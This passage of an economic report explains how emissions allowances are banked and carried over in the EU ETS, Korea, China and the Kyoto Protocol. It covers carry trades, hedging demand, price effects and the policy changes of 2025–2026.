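| 2008–2012 | 2008–2012 | Converted into 2013–2020 allowances |
| 2013–2020 | 2013 onward | Remain valid |
| 2021–2030 | 2021 onward | Remain valid |

No allowances were therefore deleted or reissued when the phase changed at the end of 2020. The number in circulation rose from 1,385,496,166 at the end of 2019 to 1,578,772,426 a year later, according to the European Commission's *ETS Market Stability Reserve to reduce auction volume* (2021). The pandemic had reduced emissions in 2020, much as the recession had in Phase II. But some of the increase was bookkeeping, because the Commission counted the UK's 2019 allowances a year late. On the Commission's instructions, the administrator of the EU's transaction log had suspended the UK's free allocation and auctions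 from January 2019, and both resumed only in early 2020.

A growing surplus in the last year of a phase helped push the price to zero in 2007. In 2020, also the last year of a phase, the yearly price was €24.40, almost the same as the €24.70 of the year before, and by 2022 it had risen to about €81. Traders had no reason to sell before the end of 2020, because unused allowances remained valid afterwards.

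Firms could no longer use offset credits from 2021, though they could still use allowances. Until then, a firm could exchange an eligible credit for an allowance and keep the allowance indefinitely. There was no last-minute rush: firms exchanged about 47 million credits for 2020, down from an average of 64 million a year for 2013–2019. Each firm could use only a limited number of credits, and many had probably reached their limit already.

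### Changes proposed in 2026

The main dispute over carry-over in 2026 concerned allowances in the reserve. On 1 April the Commission proposed that the EU stop invalidating them. On 20 October governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to keep invalidating allowances above a limit, but to raise that limit from 400 million to 700 million. The reserve could then hold up to 300 million more allowances, which governments could auction if the market ran short. Firms' own allowances would remain valid in either case.

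The European Commission proposed broader changes to the system on 17 July. It wants to return the reserve's intake rate to 12%, because it believes the higher rate has achieved its purpose, and to lower the reserve's thresholds by 4% a year as the market shrinks. From 2028, the reserve would also release allowances more gradually when the number in circulation falls towards 300 million. Under these measures, cuts in new supply would offset fewer of the saved allowances, so carry-over would become more complete for the market as a whole.

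The same proposal would slow the yearly reduction of the cap to 3.7% in 2031–2035 and 1.7% in 2036–2040, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The revision of the EU Emissions Trading System* (2026). When firms can bank allowances freely, a larger supply in the 2030s should lower the price today, because firms have less reason to save allowances. Yet on the day of the announcement, the price initially rose by more than 2%, then steadied at about €79, S&P Global reported. Traders may already have expected a looser cap, or even feared a larger change.

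The EU is also preparing a separate market, ETS2, for emissions from buildings, road transport and some other sectors, due to start in 2028. In October, EU ministers approved rules that extend ETS2's own reserve beyond 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026). The rules also double the number of allowances the reserve can release, from 20 million to 40 million, if the price rises above €45 in 2020 prices. When fewer than 260 million allowances are in circulation, the reserve will release more of them gradually.

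These rules govern how many ETS2 allowances governments auction, not how long a buyer can keep one. But a reserve that responds to the number of unused allowances makes sense only if firms can keep them from year to year. The reserve's extension suggests that lawmakers expect firms to still hold unused allowances after 2030.

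## Who holds banked allowances, and what that does to prices

At the end of 2025, companies, banks and investment funds held 1,023 million unused allowances. ESMA's *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), the yearly report of the EU's financial markets regulator, gives an average price of €74 for 2025, so the stock was worth about €76 billion. The stock at the end of 2013 was about twice as large but worth about €9 billion at that year's price. Allowances pay no interest, so at an interest rate of 3%, holding the 2025 stock for a year costs its holders about €2.3 billion in forgone interest. Power companies, factories and financial firms accept this cost for different reasons, and the price of allowances depends partly on the return that the most reluctant of them demands.

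### Why anyone keeps a spare allowance

Power companies often sell electricity one to three years before they generate it. Suppose a company agrees in 2026 to supply power in 2028 from a coal plant that will emit 900,000 tonnes of CO2. The company has fixed its income but not its carbon costs. If the allowance price rises from €74 to €90 before it buys the allowances, it loses €14.4 million. It can avoid this risk by buying them on the day it sells the electricity. The Commission counts the allowances as unused until the company surrenders them, although the company never intends to sell them.

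This hedging demand grew towards the end of Phase II because most power companies had to buy all their allowances from 2013 onward. A company that sold its 2013 electricity in 2011 could cover it immediately with a Phase II allowance, since the law let it carry the allowance forward. In *Banking of Surplus Emissions Allowances*, Neuhoff, Schopp and colleagues (2012) found that power companies at first absorbed the surplus this way.

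Factories mostly hold allowances that they received free. A steelmaker with some to spare may keep them for a busier year, or to avoid the trouble of selling them. Hintermann and colleagues cite figures showing that in Germany only about half of the firms in the system traded at all in 2009 and 2010. Of the firms that traded, almost two thirds did so just once a year. Keeping an allowance also lets a factory postpone an expensive, irreversible investment until it knows more about its future output. The allowance is then worth more to the factory than what it would cost to cut a tonne of emissions now.

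According to ESMA, financial firms bought 46% of the allowances that governments auctioned in 2025, and ten bidders bought almost 90%. More than 10,000 plants have to surrender allowances, but many of these bidders act for power companies and factories. Some investment funds bet that the price will rise, while a bank can earn money from an allowance whether the price rises or falls.

### Buying an allowance and selling a future

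Suppose a bank buys a million allowances at €74 each. On the same day it sells futures that oblige it to deliver a million allowances in a year at €76.60 each. It will receive €76.6 million for allowances that cost €74 million, a return of 3.5%. If it borrowed the money at 2.5%, it pays €1.85 million in interest and keeps €750,000. The allowance price could fall to €50 or rise to €150 in the meantime without changing this profit.

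Traders call this a carry trade, and the return it offers is the cost of carry. With S for today's price, F for the futures price and T for the number of years between them, the yearly return c is

c = (F / S)^(1/T) − 1

The trade carries a little risk, because the exchange requires the bank to put up cash as the futures price rises, and lawmakers could change the rules on old allowances before the delivery date. But the allowances cost almost nothing to store, since they are only entries in an electronic account. Competition between banks should therefore push c down to about the rate of interest.

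Margins on the carry trade can be thin. Carbon Pulse's *Banks still happy to “carry” EUA trade as utilities pull back* describes a price gap of 14 cents between allowances for delivery in December 2017 and December 2018, or 1.79% a year. On a million allowances, the trade would earn €140,000 before borrowing costs.

Even so, the return has exceeded the interest rate for most of the market's life. In *Why is Spot Carbon so Cheap and Future Carbon so Dear?*, Bredin and Parsons (2016) calculated the return from prices between 2005 and 2014, and found that it was below the interest rate at first but well above it from late 2008. *The Price of Emissions* (2026) reports that the gap persisted in later data, at more than one percentage point a year.

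Bredin and Parsons suggested that the financial crisis had made cash scarce, or that traders expected changes to the banking rules. Azzone, Baviera and Manzoni (2024), in *The puzzle of Carbon Allowance spread*, offer a more specific explanation based on what polluting companies pay to borrow. A cement maker that needs cash now but won't need its 100,000 allowances until next year can sell them at €20 each and buy futures at €20.60. It then has €2 million to use for a year and pays €2.06 million to get the allowances back, which amounts to borrowing at 3%. If its bank charges 5%, the company saves money. If enough companies do this, they push today's price down and the futures price up until the gap approaches their ordinary borrowing costs.

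Azzone and colleagues tested this on prices from 2013 to 2020. They compared the excess return on the carry trade with the extra interest that large emitters paid on their bonds, and found that the two moved together over the long run. This does not prove that one causes the other, because both could widen whenever lenders become nervous. But they found no separate link with stock or commodity markets, which counts against general market anxiety as the whole explanation. Banks could have closed the gap more cheaply, but capital rules made it expensive for them to hold allowances on their own account. To fix this, Azzone and colleagues propose that the European Central Bank accept allowances as security for loans.

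A bank that sells forward every allowance it buys doesn't reduce the surplus. Neuhoff and colleagues point out that these purchases add nothing to overall demand, because the bank needs someone else to buy the futures contracts. A power company that buys one of these contracts gains if the allowance price rises and loses if it falls, even though the bank holds the allowance.

ESMA's data on futures and similar contracts show that on an average day in 2025, banks and investment firms had contracts to deliver a net 423 million allowances. Power companies, factories and other non-financial firms had contracts to receive a net 368 million, and investment funds a net 48 million. These figures cover contracts, not allowances held in accounts. But if the banks and investment firms held just enough allowances to meet their commitments, they bore no price risk on about two fifths of all banked allowances.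 Non-financial firms would then have borne most of the price risk on the total stock, apart from whatever the funds owned outright.

### How much surplus power companies could absorb

Hedging demand has a limit. A power company can buy its allowances somewhat earlier than usual if they look cheap, but it has no reason to hedge electricity it hasn't sold. Once power companies and factories have all they want, somebody has to hold the remaining allowances as a bet on the price.

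Neuhoff and colleagues expected the surplus to go well past that point, reaching 2.7 billion allowances by 2013 or 2014. They also found, in a survey that Bredin and Parsons cite, that hedgers expected a return of about 5% a year and speculators at least 10–15%.

*The Role of Hedging in Carbon Markets* estimates that power companies' hedging could absorb a surplus of 1.1 billion allowances if they expected no return from holding them, and up to 1.6 billion if they expected 10% a year. On average, each extra percentage point of return would lead them to hold about 50 million more. If the surplus is larger still, today's price has to fall further below the expected future price to attract speculators.

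The price of allowances can fall a great deal even if nobody's expectations about the future change. If everyone in 2013 had expected an allowance to cost €20 in 2020, the 2013 price would still have depended on who had to hold the last banked allowance.

| Yearly return the last holder wants | Price in 2013 if everyone expects €20 in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 5% | €14.20 |
| 10% | €10.30 |
| 15% | €7.50 |

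The surplus peaked at about 2.1 billion allowances, less than Neuhoff and colleagues had forecast but still at least half a billion more than hedging could absorb on these estimates. Their argument therefore still holds. It implies that the size of the bank affects prices, whereas in the simplest theory only the total supply of allowances over the years does. It also gave governments a reason to remove part of the surplus. *The Role of Hedging in Carbon Markets* recommended a cut of about 1.3 billion, which would have brought the surplus back within the range power companies could hold.

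According to *Procrastinating Reform*, which reviews the debate, the economist Stephen Salant disputed this in 2016, arguing that regulatory risk could explain the price movements equally well. In a hypothetical case, traders want a return of only 5% a year but see an even chance that the 2020 price will be €20 or, if politicians leave the cap too loose, €4. They expect €12 on average and will pay about €8.50 in 2013. Traders who were sure of €20 but wanted a return of 13% a year would pay the same, so the price alone isn't enough to tell which kind of trader is in the market.

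The two explanations have different consequences for policy. If the problem is a lack of willing holders, postponing auctions raises the price by leaving fewer allowances to hold. If traders instead doubt that politicians will keep the cap tight, postponing auctions does little to reassure them.

Later price changes fit Salant's account somewhat better. The price rose from €5.80 in 2017 to €15.50 in 2018, while the number of banked allowances stayed at about 1.65 billion. A shortage of willing holders should have eased only gradually as the stock shrank, but a change in expected policy could move the price at once. Traders may also have foreseen that the stock was about to shrink, so the price rise does not rule out a shortage of willing holders as the explanation.

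It's hard to say whether the present bank still exceeds hedging demand. The bank, at 1.023 billion allowances, is just below the old range for hedging demand of 1.1–1.6 billion, but plants in the system now emit far less than they did in 2013. If hedging demand had fallen in proportion to emissions, it would be very roughly 0.6–0.9 billion. Yet investment funds' net futures position equals less than 5% of the bank, which suggests that factories and power companies are willing to hold more than that.

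### Whether the Phase II surplus was efficient

Ellerman, Valero and Zaklan (2015), in *An analysis of allowance banking in the EU ETS*, argued that a well-run market would build up a large surplus in its early years even if governments had set the cap correctly. When a cap falls every year, firms can save money by cutting emissions more than they must at the start and using the saved allowances later, when cuts are more expensive. In their view, the many commentators who took the surplus at the end of Phase II as proof that governments had issued too many allowances had overlooked this possibility.

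A simplified calculation shows how large. Assume that without a carbon price, emissions would stay at the level of the opening cap, and that the cap falls by 37 million tonnes every year, as it did in Phase III. Assume also that the cost of cutting one more tonne rises in a straight line from zero. The price rises at the rate of return r that holders want, so the yearly cuts grow at the same rate. If the bank runs out after T years, cuts in that year must equal the whole gap of 37T million tonnes between the opening cap and the current one. Total cuts up to then must equal the total reduction in the cap, which is 37T²/2. Together these conditions give

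37T × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r = 37T² / 2

This holds when rT is about 1.59. At a return of 4%, the bank therefore lasts 40 years.

| Return holders want | Years until the bank runs out | Largest bank |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 53 | 3.5 billion |
| 4% | 40 | 2.0 billion |
| 5% | 32 | 1.3 billion |
| 10% | 16 | 0.3 billion |
| 15% | 11 | 0.1 billion |

At 4%, the calculation gives almost exactly the EU's 2013 surplus. Ellerman and colleagues ran fuller simulations with parameters chosen to fit the EU and concluded that efficient saving was "at least a partial explanation" of the gap between the cap and emissions.

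"Partial" seems right, because the size of the bank is weak evidence on its own. Doubling the required return cuts the largest bank to a quarter of its size, so almost any surplus looks efficient at some plausible rate. The timing of the real surplus also fits the calculation poorly. At 4%, the calculated bank holds 1.2 billion allowances after five years and peaks after 14, whereas the real surplus peaked within six years of the start of Phase II. Firms would also have had to cut emissions by about 300 million tonnes in the first year, when the cap required no cuts, compared with an estimated 50–100 million tonnes a year in Phase I.

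The recession and the offset credits account for much of this gap. The credits are partly consistent with the efficiency argument, because a firm that bought a cheap credit to cover its 2011 emissions and kept its allowance for 2015 was saving for a tighter cap, as the theory predicts. The recession was unexpected, and efficient trading would have led to a sudden fall in the price and a larger bank, which is roughly what happened. Ellerman and colleagues also explored the effect of such an unexpected change in emissions.

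Their account is harder to reconcile with the survey of speculators. If the last holder wanted a return of 10–15% a year, the efficient bank would have been at most a few hundred million allowances, and the actual surplus was several times that. If holders were content with 4%, the surplus was about the right size, but the low price must have reflected doubts about future policy. The studies agree that firms had good reasons to save many of the allowances, but leave open whether firms would have chosen to save 2 billion if the recession had not left them with so many.

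### Whether free banking steadies the price

The case for free banking is that it softens the effect of temporary shocks on prices. Firms that can save allowances have little reason to sell them cheaply after a mild winter, which would explain why weather mostly stopped affecting the price in Phase II. Free banking also removes the final deadline at which a small surplus can make every spare allowance worthless.

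Koch and colleagues, cited in a review by Hintermann and colleagues, found that forward-looking measures of economic activity affected the allowance price in Phase II, while measures of past activity did not. Traders who can bank allowances should behave this way, since they care about what the allowances will be worth later.

The same finding also supports the case against banking. If traders price an allowance by its expected later value, today's price moves whenever that expectation changes, including when traders change their minds about what politicians will do in ten years. If they lower their forecast for the 2035 price from €150 to €120, a fall of 20%, the price they will pay today also falls by 20%, whatever return they require. If allowances expired in 2026, the forecast for 2035 would have no such effect.

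According to *The economics of the EU ETS market stability reserve*, allowances traded above zero during the years of surplus only because of expectations about the future. When the market price was below €8, several oil companies were using internal carbon prices of €35 or more to judge new projects. Companies choose such figures partly out of caution, but the figures show how widely views about the future could differ from the market's.

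Dubois and colleagues estimated how strongly policy changes affect carbon prices when firms can bank allowances. In their model, the EU's 2023 decision to lower the cap faster raised the carbon price by 40–50% compared with earlier projections. They also found that firms start cutting emissions when lawmakers announce a tighter cap, before it takes effect. This sensitivity to future policy gives firms time to spread out their cuts. But it does harm when traders expect a policy that is never implemented, since companies may build or cancel plants in response to a price that later reverses.

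Recent prices show how closely banking ties the present to the future.

| Year | Bank at year-end | Average price | Price for delivery in five years | Return implied by the two prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,112 million | €83 | €97 | 3.2% a year |
| 2024 | 1,148 million | €65 | €77 | 3.4% a year |
| 2025 | 1,023 million | €74 | €88 | 3.5% a year |

The figures come from ESMA, except for the last column, which applies the cost-of-carry formula to them. In 2024 the current price fell by 22% and the five-year price by 21%. In 2025 both rose by 14%. In 2007, by contrast, the price of an expiring allowance fell to almost nothing while the price for delivery in 2008 stayed near €20.

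Banked allowances did not prevent large price swings. The price fell by 26% in two months in early 2025, when the United States announced new tariffs and the economic outlook worsened. It then climbed to €90 in January 2026, as traders anticipated fewer auctions and a tighter cap, and dropped to €64 in March, ahead of the EU's review of the system. By July it was back at about €79. War in the Middle East was pushing up energy prices in early 2026, so the review was probably not the only cause of the drop to €64. Firms held enough spare allowances to cover about a year of emissions, so they were in no danger of running short that spring.

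The size of the bank does not predict the price well either. From 2023 to 2024, the bank grew by only 3% while the price fell by more than a fifth. The market stability reserve complicates any such comparison because it cuts future auctions when the bank is large.

Investment funds may add to price swings. They built up record bets on a rising price in late 2025, then cut them sharply in early 2026 as the price fell. ESMA notes that funds tend to follow price movements, so they may have amplified the fall without starting it. A power company that has already sold its electricity for 2028 has less reason to sell its allowances in response to the same news, because it will still need them.

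On balance, free banking has made the EU price less sensitive to weather and deadlines, but more sensitive to lasting changes in the economy or in policy. Hintermann and colleagues regard part of that sensitivity as a merit, since the price fell during the recession and lowered companies' costs when they could least afford them. A fixed carbon tax would not have done so, although it would probably have cut emissions more. They also acknowledge that economists cannot say whether the level of the price was right, because nobody can observe what firms would have emitted without the system or what their cuts cost.

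## Partial carry-over in Korea, China and the Kyoto Protocol

The EU first let unused allowances expire and later let firms keep them all. South Korea and China have instead let companies carry over a limited number, which depends mainly on how many allowances a company has sold. Countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol agreed in 2012 that they could keep all their leftover national units, but with restrictions on how they could use and trade them.

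### Limits and discounts in the two-period example

In the example from the start of this report, the cap is 100 allowances in each period, and the price is 90 − Q in the first period and 150 − Q in the second. Firms carry over 30 allowances if they can bank freely and none if allowances expire.

Suppose firms may carry over at most 10 allowances. They use 90 in the first period, at a price of 0, and carry 10 into the second, when they use 110 at a price of 40. If the limit is 20, firms have to cut their first-period use to 80 to carry over that many. This raises the first-period price to 10 and lowers the second-period price to 30.

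| Rule | Use, first period | Use, second period | Total use | Price, first period | Price, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances expire | 90 | 100 | 190 | 0 | 50 |
| Limit of 10 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 0 | 40 |
| Limit of 20 | 80 | 120 | 200 | 10 | 30 |
| Free banking | 70 | 130 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Two old for one new | 72 | 114 | 186 | 18 | 36 |

The first-period price stays at zero for any carry-over limit up to 10. Firms have 10 allowances to spare even when allowances cost nothing, so they can fill a limit of 10 without cutting emissions. If a firm did cut a tonne, it would free an allowance that nobody could use or carry forward, so no one would pay for it. The price rises above zero only when the limit exceeds 10, because firms then have to cut emissions to fill it.

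A tight limit on carry-over is therefore an awkward compromise. A limit of 10 adds 10 old allowances to the second period's supply but gives firms no more reason to cut emissions in the first period than a complete ban would.

It also makes permission to carry over allowances valuable, and the authorities have to distribute that permission. Under a limit of 10, an allowance is worth 0 in the first period but 40 in the second, so permission to carry one over is worth 40, and all 10 permissions are worth 400. Under a limit of 20, each permission is worth 20, and the total is again 400. Under free banking, permission is worth nothing because everyone has it.

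A discount works without such permissions. If firms receive one new allowance for every two old ones, they save allowances until an old one costs half as much as a new one. If they save B old allowances, the first-period price is B − 10 and the second-period price is 50 − B/2. The first price is half the second when B is 28. Firms then use 72 allowances in the first period and 114 in the second, at prices of 18 and 36.

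The first price is thus nearly as high as under free banking, while peak use falls from 130 to 114. But firms save 28 allowances to gain 14, so 14 disappear and total use is 186, even lower than when allowances expire.

### Why Korea and China reward sellers

Korea and China give most of the permissions to companies that sell allowances. In both systems the basic formula is

carry-over limit = fixed amount + k × net sales

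where net sales are the allowances a company has sold minus those it has bought, and k is a number that the government chooses. The fixed amount can be zero.

China and Korea both wanted companies to sell their spare allowances. Chinese companies were hoarding them, and S&P Global reported that the rule proposed in 2024 would encourage them to sell. Korea introduced its limit to increase the supply of allowances for sale. If companies with a surplus don't sell, those that are short may struggle to comply even though there are enough allowances for everyone.

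Suppose a Korean steelmaker has a million spare allowances and may carry over as many as it sells. If it sells none, they all expire, but if it sells half, it can keep the rest. More generally, if a company may carry over a fixed amount F plus k times its sales, it has to sell at least (S − F) / (1 + k) of its S spare allowances to avoid losing any.

The table applies the carry-over rules to a company with a million spare allowances and no earlier sales. The rules come from *Korea Emissions Trading System (K-ETS)* and *Compare ETS*, two pages by the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), an association of governments.

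| System and year of allowances | Carry-over limit | Must sell, out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 2018 | 3 × net sales | 250,000 |
| Korea, 2019 | 2 × net sales | 333,000 |
| Korea, 2020 | 1 × net sales | 500,000 |
| Korea, 2021–2022 | 2 × net sales | 333,000 |
| Korea, 2023–2024 | 1 × net sales | 500,000 |
| Korea, 2025 | 5 × net sales | 167,000 |
| Korea, 2026 | 6 × net sales | 143,000 |
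| Korea, 2030 | 10 × net sales | 91,000 |
| China, power, from 2024 | 10,000 + 1.5 × net sales | 396,000 |
| China, steel, cement and aluminium | 100,000 + 1.5 × net sales | 360,000 |

For 2018–2020, a Korean company could choose a fixed limit instead if it was higher. The fixed limit for 2018 allowances was 75,000 for large emitters and 15,000 for smaller ones, and it shrank each year after that. China counts a power company's net sales from 2019 to 2024, so a company that had sold early already had room to carry allowances over.

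The formula can make a company accept a very low price. For example, a Korean company might have two spare allowances that it expects to be worth 10,000 won each next year. When k is 1, selling one for almost nothing lets it keep the other, which is better than losing both.

Net sales also require net buyers. Suppose companies with a surplus have 50 million spare allowances, and companies with a shortfall need 10 million. With k at 1, the surplus companies can sell 10 million and carry over another 10 million. The remaining 30 million expire unless someone buys more than they need, so sellers undercut one another to find a buyer. With k at 5, the surplus companies could carry over all 40 million unsold allowances.

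The rule is therefore tightest, and pushes the price down most, when the surplus is large and few companies are short. Korea's borrowing rules can make this worse. From 2021, a company could cover up to 15% of its obligation from the next year's allocation, and for 2026 it can cover 30%. A company that borrows does not have to buy, so companies with a surplus have fewer customers and earn fewer permissions to carry allowances over.

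### Korea tightens its limit, then loosens it

Korea opened its market in 2015 and introduced the carry-over limit in 2017. By 2023 two Korean bodies were blaming it for low prices.

The Korea Development Institute, a government-funded research institute, found in July 2023 that allowance prices had fallen even though Korea had made its climate targets much stricter. According to Asia Business Daily's *KDI "Emission Allowance Carryover Restrictions Should Be Gradually Eased"*, the institute attributed the fall to the carry-over limit. Companies were buying cheap allowances instead of investing in equipment to reduce their emissions. The government's climate fund, which depends on revenue from allowance auctions, was also shrinking. The institute recommended easing the limit gradually.

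Two months later, the Korean Chamber of Commerce and Industry argued that companies had rushed to sell because they feared their allowances would expire. The carry-over limit was about to fall from twice a company's net sales to an amount equal to them, according to Asia Business Daily's *To Stabilize the Greenhouse Gas Emission Trading Market*. The chamber had an interest in blaming the rule because it represents businesses, including some that lose money when the price of their spare allowances falls. It also mentioned the drop in emissions during the pandemic.

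The surplus itself was probably an important cause. Companies in the Korean system emitted 549.9 million tonnes in 2023, while the cap without reserves was 584.5 million. The surplus was nearly 35 million allowances, or about 6% of the cap, close to the share that went unused in the EU's Phase I.

Demand for offset credits also collapsed. Companies converted 7.6 million credits for use in 2023 but surrendered fewer than 733,000. For 2024 they surrendered only about 71,000. ICAP attributes this to most companies having enough allowances.

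The carry-over limit determined how much of the surplus companies had to sell quickly or lose, but it did not create the surplus. The pandemic and the allocation would have lowered the price even with unrestricted banking, though companies could then have saved the surplus for stricter years.

Korea reversed course for 2025 allowances by raising the carry-over limit to five times net sales. The multiple will rise by one each year from 2026, reaching ten in 2030. At that level, a company with 11 spare allowances has to sell only one to bank the rest, which is close to unrestricted banking. From 2026, companies that are short of allowances no longer have to meet the net-sales condition, so they can buy other companies' surplus.

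The price of a 2025 allowance rose almost 50%, from 8,580 won in August 2025 to 12,750 won on 12 February 2026. Eco-Business' *South Korea carbon prices jump nearly 50 per cent* attributes this to the stricter caps for 2026–2030. Those caps average about 472 million allowances a year excluding reserves, compared with 562.5 million in 2025.

A cap for 2026 can raise the price of a 2025 allowance only if someone can use that allowance in 2026. The carry-over rule allowed this, so traders paid more for 2025 allowances because of future scarcity. It is unclear from the price rise alone how much of it would have happened under the old carry-over limit. Companies can carry 2025 allowances only into 2026, so the price of these allowances depends less on caps after 2026 than it would under unlimited banking.

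### China's rush to sell in 2025

China's national market opened in 2021, when power companies had to cover emissions dating back to 2019. At first they could bank unused allowances without limit. The financial data company LSEG estimates in its *H1 2026 China ETS Supply, Demand & Price Update* (2026) that the government issued 9.01 billion allowances for the first compliance period, against emissions of 8.68 billion tonnes, a surplus of about 330 million.

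China has no fixed cap because the government gives companies allowances according to how much they produce. A surplus builds up when companies emit less per unit of output than the government's benchmark.

Under the 2024 rule, power companies could still use any of their old allowances for 2023 and 2024 emissions, but most companies could carry only a limited number beyond the end of 2025. Allowances above the limit would then become void.

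Prices began 2025 near their highest level and fell for most of the year.

| Date | Price per tonne | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day of 2025 | 97.01 yuan | Before most companies started selling |
| March 2025, quarterly low | 86.13 yuan | Offset credits return to the market |
| 23 October 2025 | 45 yuan, large private deals | Companies sell before the deadline |
| 18 November 2025 | 61.76 yuan | New carry-over terms, after trading |
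| 19 November 2025 | 66.86 yuan | First trading day after the announcement |
| Start of January 2026 | 74.63 yuan | Deadline has passed |
| End of March 2026 | 79.54 yuan | Companies build up reserves |
| 31 July 2026 | 98.59 yuan | Draft proposes ending the rule |
| 4 September 2026 | 93.66 yuan | Final allocation plan published |

The figures for early 2025 come from a review by the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics (DICP), *2025年全国碳市场交易数据分析及各季度运行报告* (2026). The October price was below the 51.23 yuan at which the market opened four years earlier, according to Energy Connects' *China's Bulk Carbon Allowances Being Offered Below Launch Prices* (2025).

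The rule did increase trading. Companies traded allowances for 235 million tonnes in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's national carbon market maintains stable operation in 2025* (2026). However, the average price fell by 35%, from 96.02 to 62.36 yuan, so the total value of trade fell by about a fifth. LSEG and *碳配额收紧结转政策取消 碳价反弹窗口已开启* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, both link the lower price to the carry-over rule.

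Much of the extra trade also came too late in the year to support a year-round market. Companies traded only 6.5 million tonnes in the first quarter of 2025. DICP's mid-year review, *2025年上半年碳市场运行与政策盘点* (2025), reports a jump to 32.2 million tonnes, partly because companies were selling to increase the number of allowances they could carry over. But more than four fifths of the year's trade still took place in the second half.

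Trading volume in the first quarter of 2026 was 19.9 million tonnes, three times as much as a year earlier. DICP's *2026年一季度碳交易市场运行与政策盘点* (2026) explains that some companies were building up reserves before allocations became tighter, and that steel, cement and aluminium producers had joined the market. Trading stayed higher after the deadline, but the addition of these sectors makes it hard to attribute this to the carry-over rule.

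### Evidence that the Chinese rule lowered prices

The best evidence comes from China in November 2025. After trading closed on 18 November, the environment ministry announced that steel, cement and aluminium companies could each carry over 100,000 allowances plus 1.5 times their net sales. The fixed amount for power companies was only 10,000. The next day, the price rose by 8.3%, its largest daily increase of the year.

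Argus' *China's CEA prices surge on new sector carry-over rules* (2025) quotes a market participant as saying that traders had expected the new sectors to face the same strict rule as power companies. The news therefore surprised traders, and the price moved in the direction that the two-period example predicts. This price move is stronger evidence than the French and Polish announcements in the EU's Phase I. The test is imperfect because the ministry's plan also set out how many allowances the new sectors would receive.

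The size of the concession helps explain the reaction. The three new sectors contained 1,291 companies in 2025, so their fixed amounts alone could let them carry over about 129 million allowances, compared with about 21 million for the 2,087 power companies. The new sectors had no surplus for 2024, because the government gave them exactly enough allowances to match their verified emissions. If they could use their spare limit to carry over allowances that power companies had to sell, they had a good reason to buy them, and Argus reported that traders expected such demand.

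The price of China's offset credits, known as CCERs, is further evidence. Companies can use some of these credits instead of allowances, so they would not normally cost more, but in the first half of 2025 their price rose to more than 20% above that of allowances. DICP suggests that buyers valued them more because newly issued credits had no expiry date, while the carry-over of allowances was limited. It adds that the credits may also have been attractive for international use, such as in the global scheme for offsetting airline emissions.

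By early September 2026, credits were again closing at lower prices than allowances, according to Sxcoal's *Weekly*, a market review from a Chinese coal news service. This fits the expiry explanation, because by then the 2025 deadline had passed and the ministry had proposed ending the rule. A larger supply of credits could also have caused the change.

Allowances kept some value under the partial rule, whereas the EU's ban had made them worthless in 2007. Even at 45 yuan, they sold for almost half the January price, because companies could carry over some of their surplus and those that were short still had to buy. But a company that bought an allowance at 60 yuan in early November 2025 and was able to keep it could have sold it ten months later for 93.66 yuan, a gain of 56%. If banking had been unrestricted, traders who expected such a gain would have bid up the price in November. Some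 of the increase came from later news, though, so traders could not have expected all of it.

### The proposal to scrap the rule

On 27 July 2026, China's environment ministry proposed ending the carry-over policy in a draft allocation plan for 2025 and 2026. Commentators disagreed about what this meant. Sxcoal's *China tightens carbon market rules, cuts free quotas for power sector* describes the policy as allowing companies to carry surplus allowances forward, which suggests they would lose this option. According to the analysis on 中财网, the change would end the pressure to sell, and the market would favour sellers again.

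These readings imply opposite effects on the price, because a complete ban would give companies with a surplus even more reason to sell before the deadline, while free banking would remove that reason. Sxcoal's *Weekly* reported that the price rose by 5.35% in the week of the announcement, to 98.59 yuan. That rise fits free banking better. But the draft also proposed reducing the power sector's benchmark by 0.35% in each of the two years and giving less help to plants that run at partial load. Either measure could have raised the price on its own.

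The ministry published the final plan at the start of September. It keeps free allocation based on emissions per unit of output, according to 高's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *全国碳市场配额分配相关方案印发* (2026). Neither 高 nor Sxcoal reported whether the ministry had kept the carry-over proposal. Companies traded 99.6 million tonnes between January and 4 September, so the 2026 total will exceed the 2025 total only if trading surges again near the end of the year.

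### Thirteen billion spare Kyoto units

In Korea and China, companies hold the allowances, and a ministry can change the rules for all the companies. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the main holders were the countries that had to agree to the rules.

*Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss, 2013), a paper for the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, cites an estimate that countries would have a surplus of more than 13 billion assigned amount units (AAUs) from 2008–2012. Russia had 5.8 billion, Ukraine 2.6 billion and Poland 0.8 billion. The total surplus was more than seven times what firms carried into Phase III of the EU ETS.

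Most of the surplus of Kyoto units came from economic decline rather than climate policy. Negotiators in 1997 based the targets on 1990 emissions, but emissions in Russia and much of eastern Europe had already fallen sharply as their industries collapsed. These countries received units for emissions they no longer produced, which critics called "hot air". The economic crisis later added to the surplus in western Europe.

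The Protocol already limited the carry-over of every type of unit except AAUs, which made up most of the surplus. A country could carry over credits from projects in developing countries up to 2.5% of its assigned amount, and credits from projects in other countries with targets up to another 2.5%. It could not carry over units earned from forests and land use. Kollmuss warned that if countries used all 13 billion surplus units, those with targets for 2013–2020 could comply without further cuts until well after 2020.

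African countries, small island states and Brazil each proposed strict limits on carry-over, which developing countries then combined into a joint proposal. The EU could not agree on a position for three years because Poland opposed any change. It reached an internal compromise only in the second week of the Doha conference in December 2012, and the final agreement was very similar to that compromise.

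### A separate account and a limit on buyers

The Doha decision let countries keep every leftover AAU but made the units much less useful. Each country with a target for 2013–2020 had to put its leftover units in a separate account, the previous period surplus reserve (UNFCCC, *Report of the Conference of the Parties*, 2013).

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country could use units carried over from the first period only when countries settled their accounts after the second period, and only for emissions above its new assigned amount. A country with a new limit of 800 million tonnes that emitted 830 million could cover the extra 30 million with old units, but it could use none if it emitted 780 million. Kollmuss notes that a country also could not sell its new units abroad and then use old ones to meet its own target.

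Countries could trade old units only between these separate accounts, and each buyer could buy no more than 2% of its own assigned amount for the first period. Sellers had no such limit, so in principle Ukraine could sell to many countries.

The Korean and Chinese rules reward a holder for selling, since both countries wanted their companies to trade more. The Doha rule restricted the buyer instead, which suited most governments there because they wanted to keep the old units from replacing new emission cuts.

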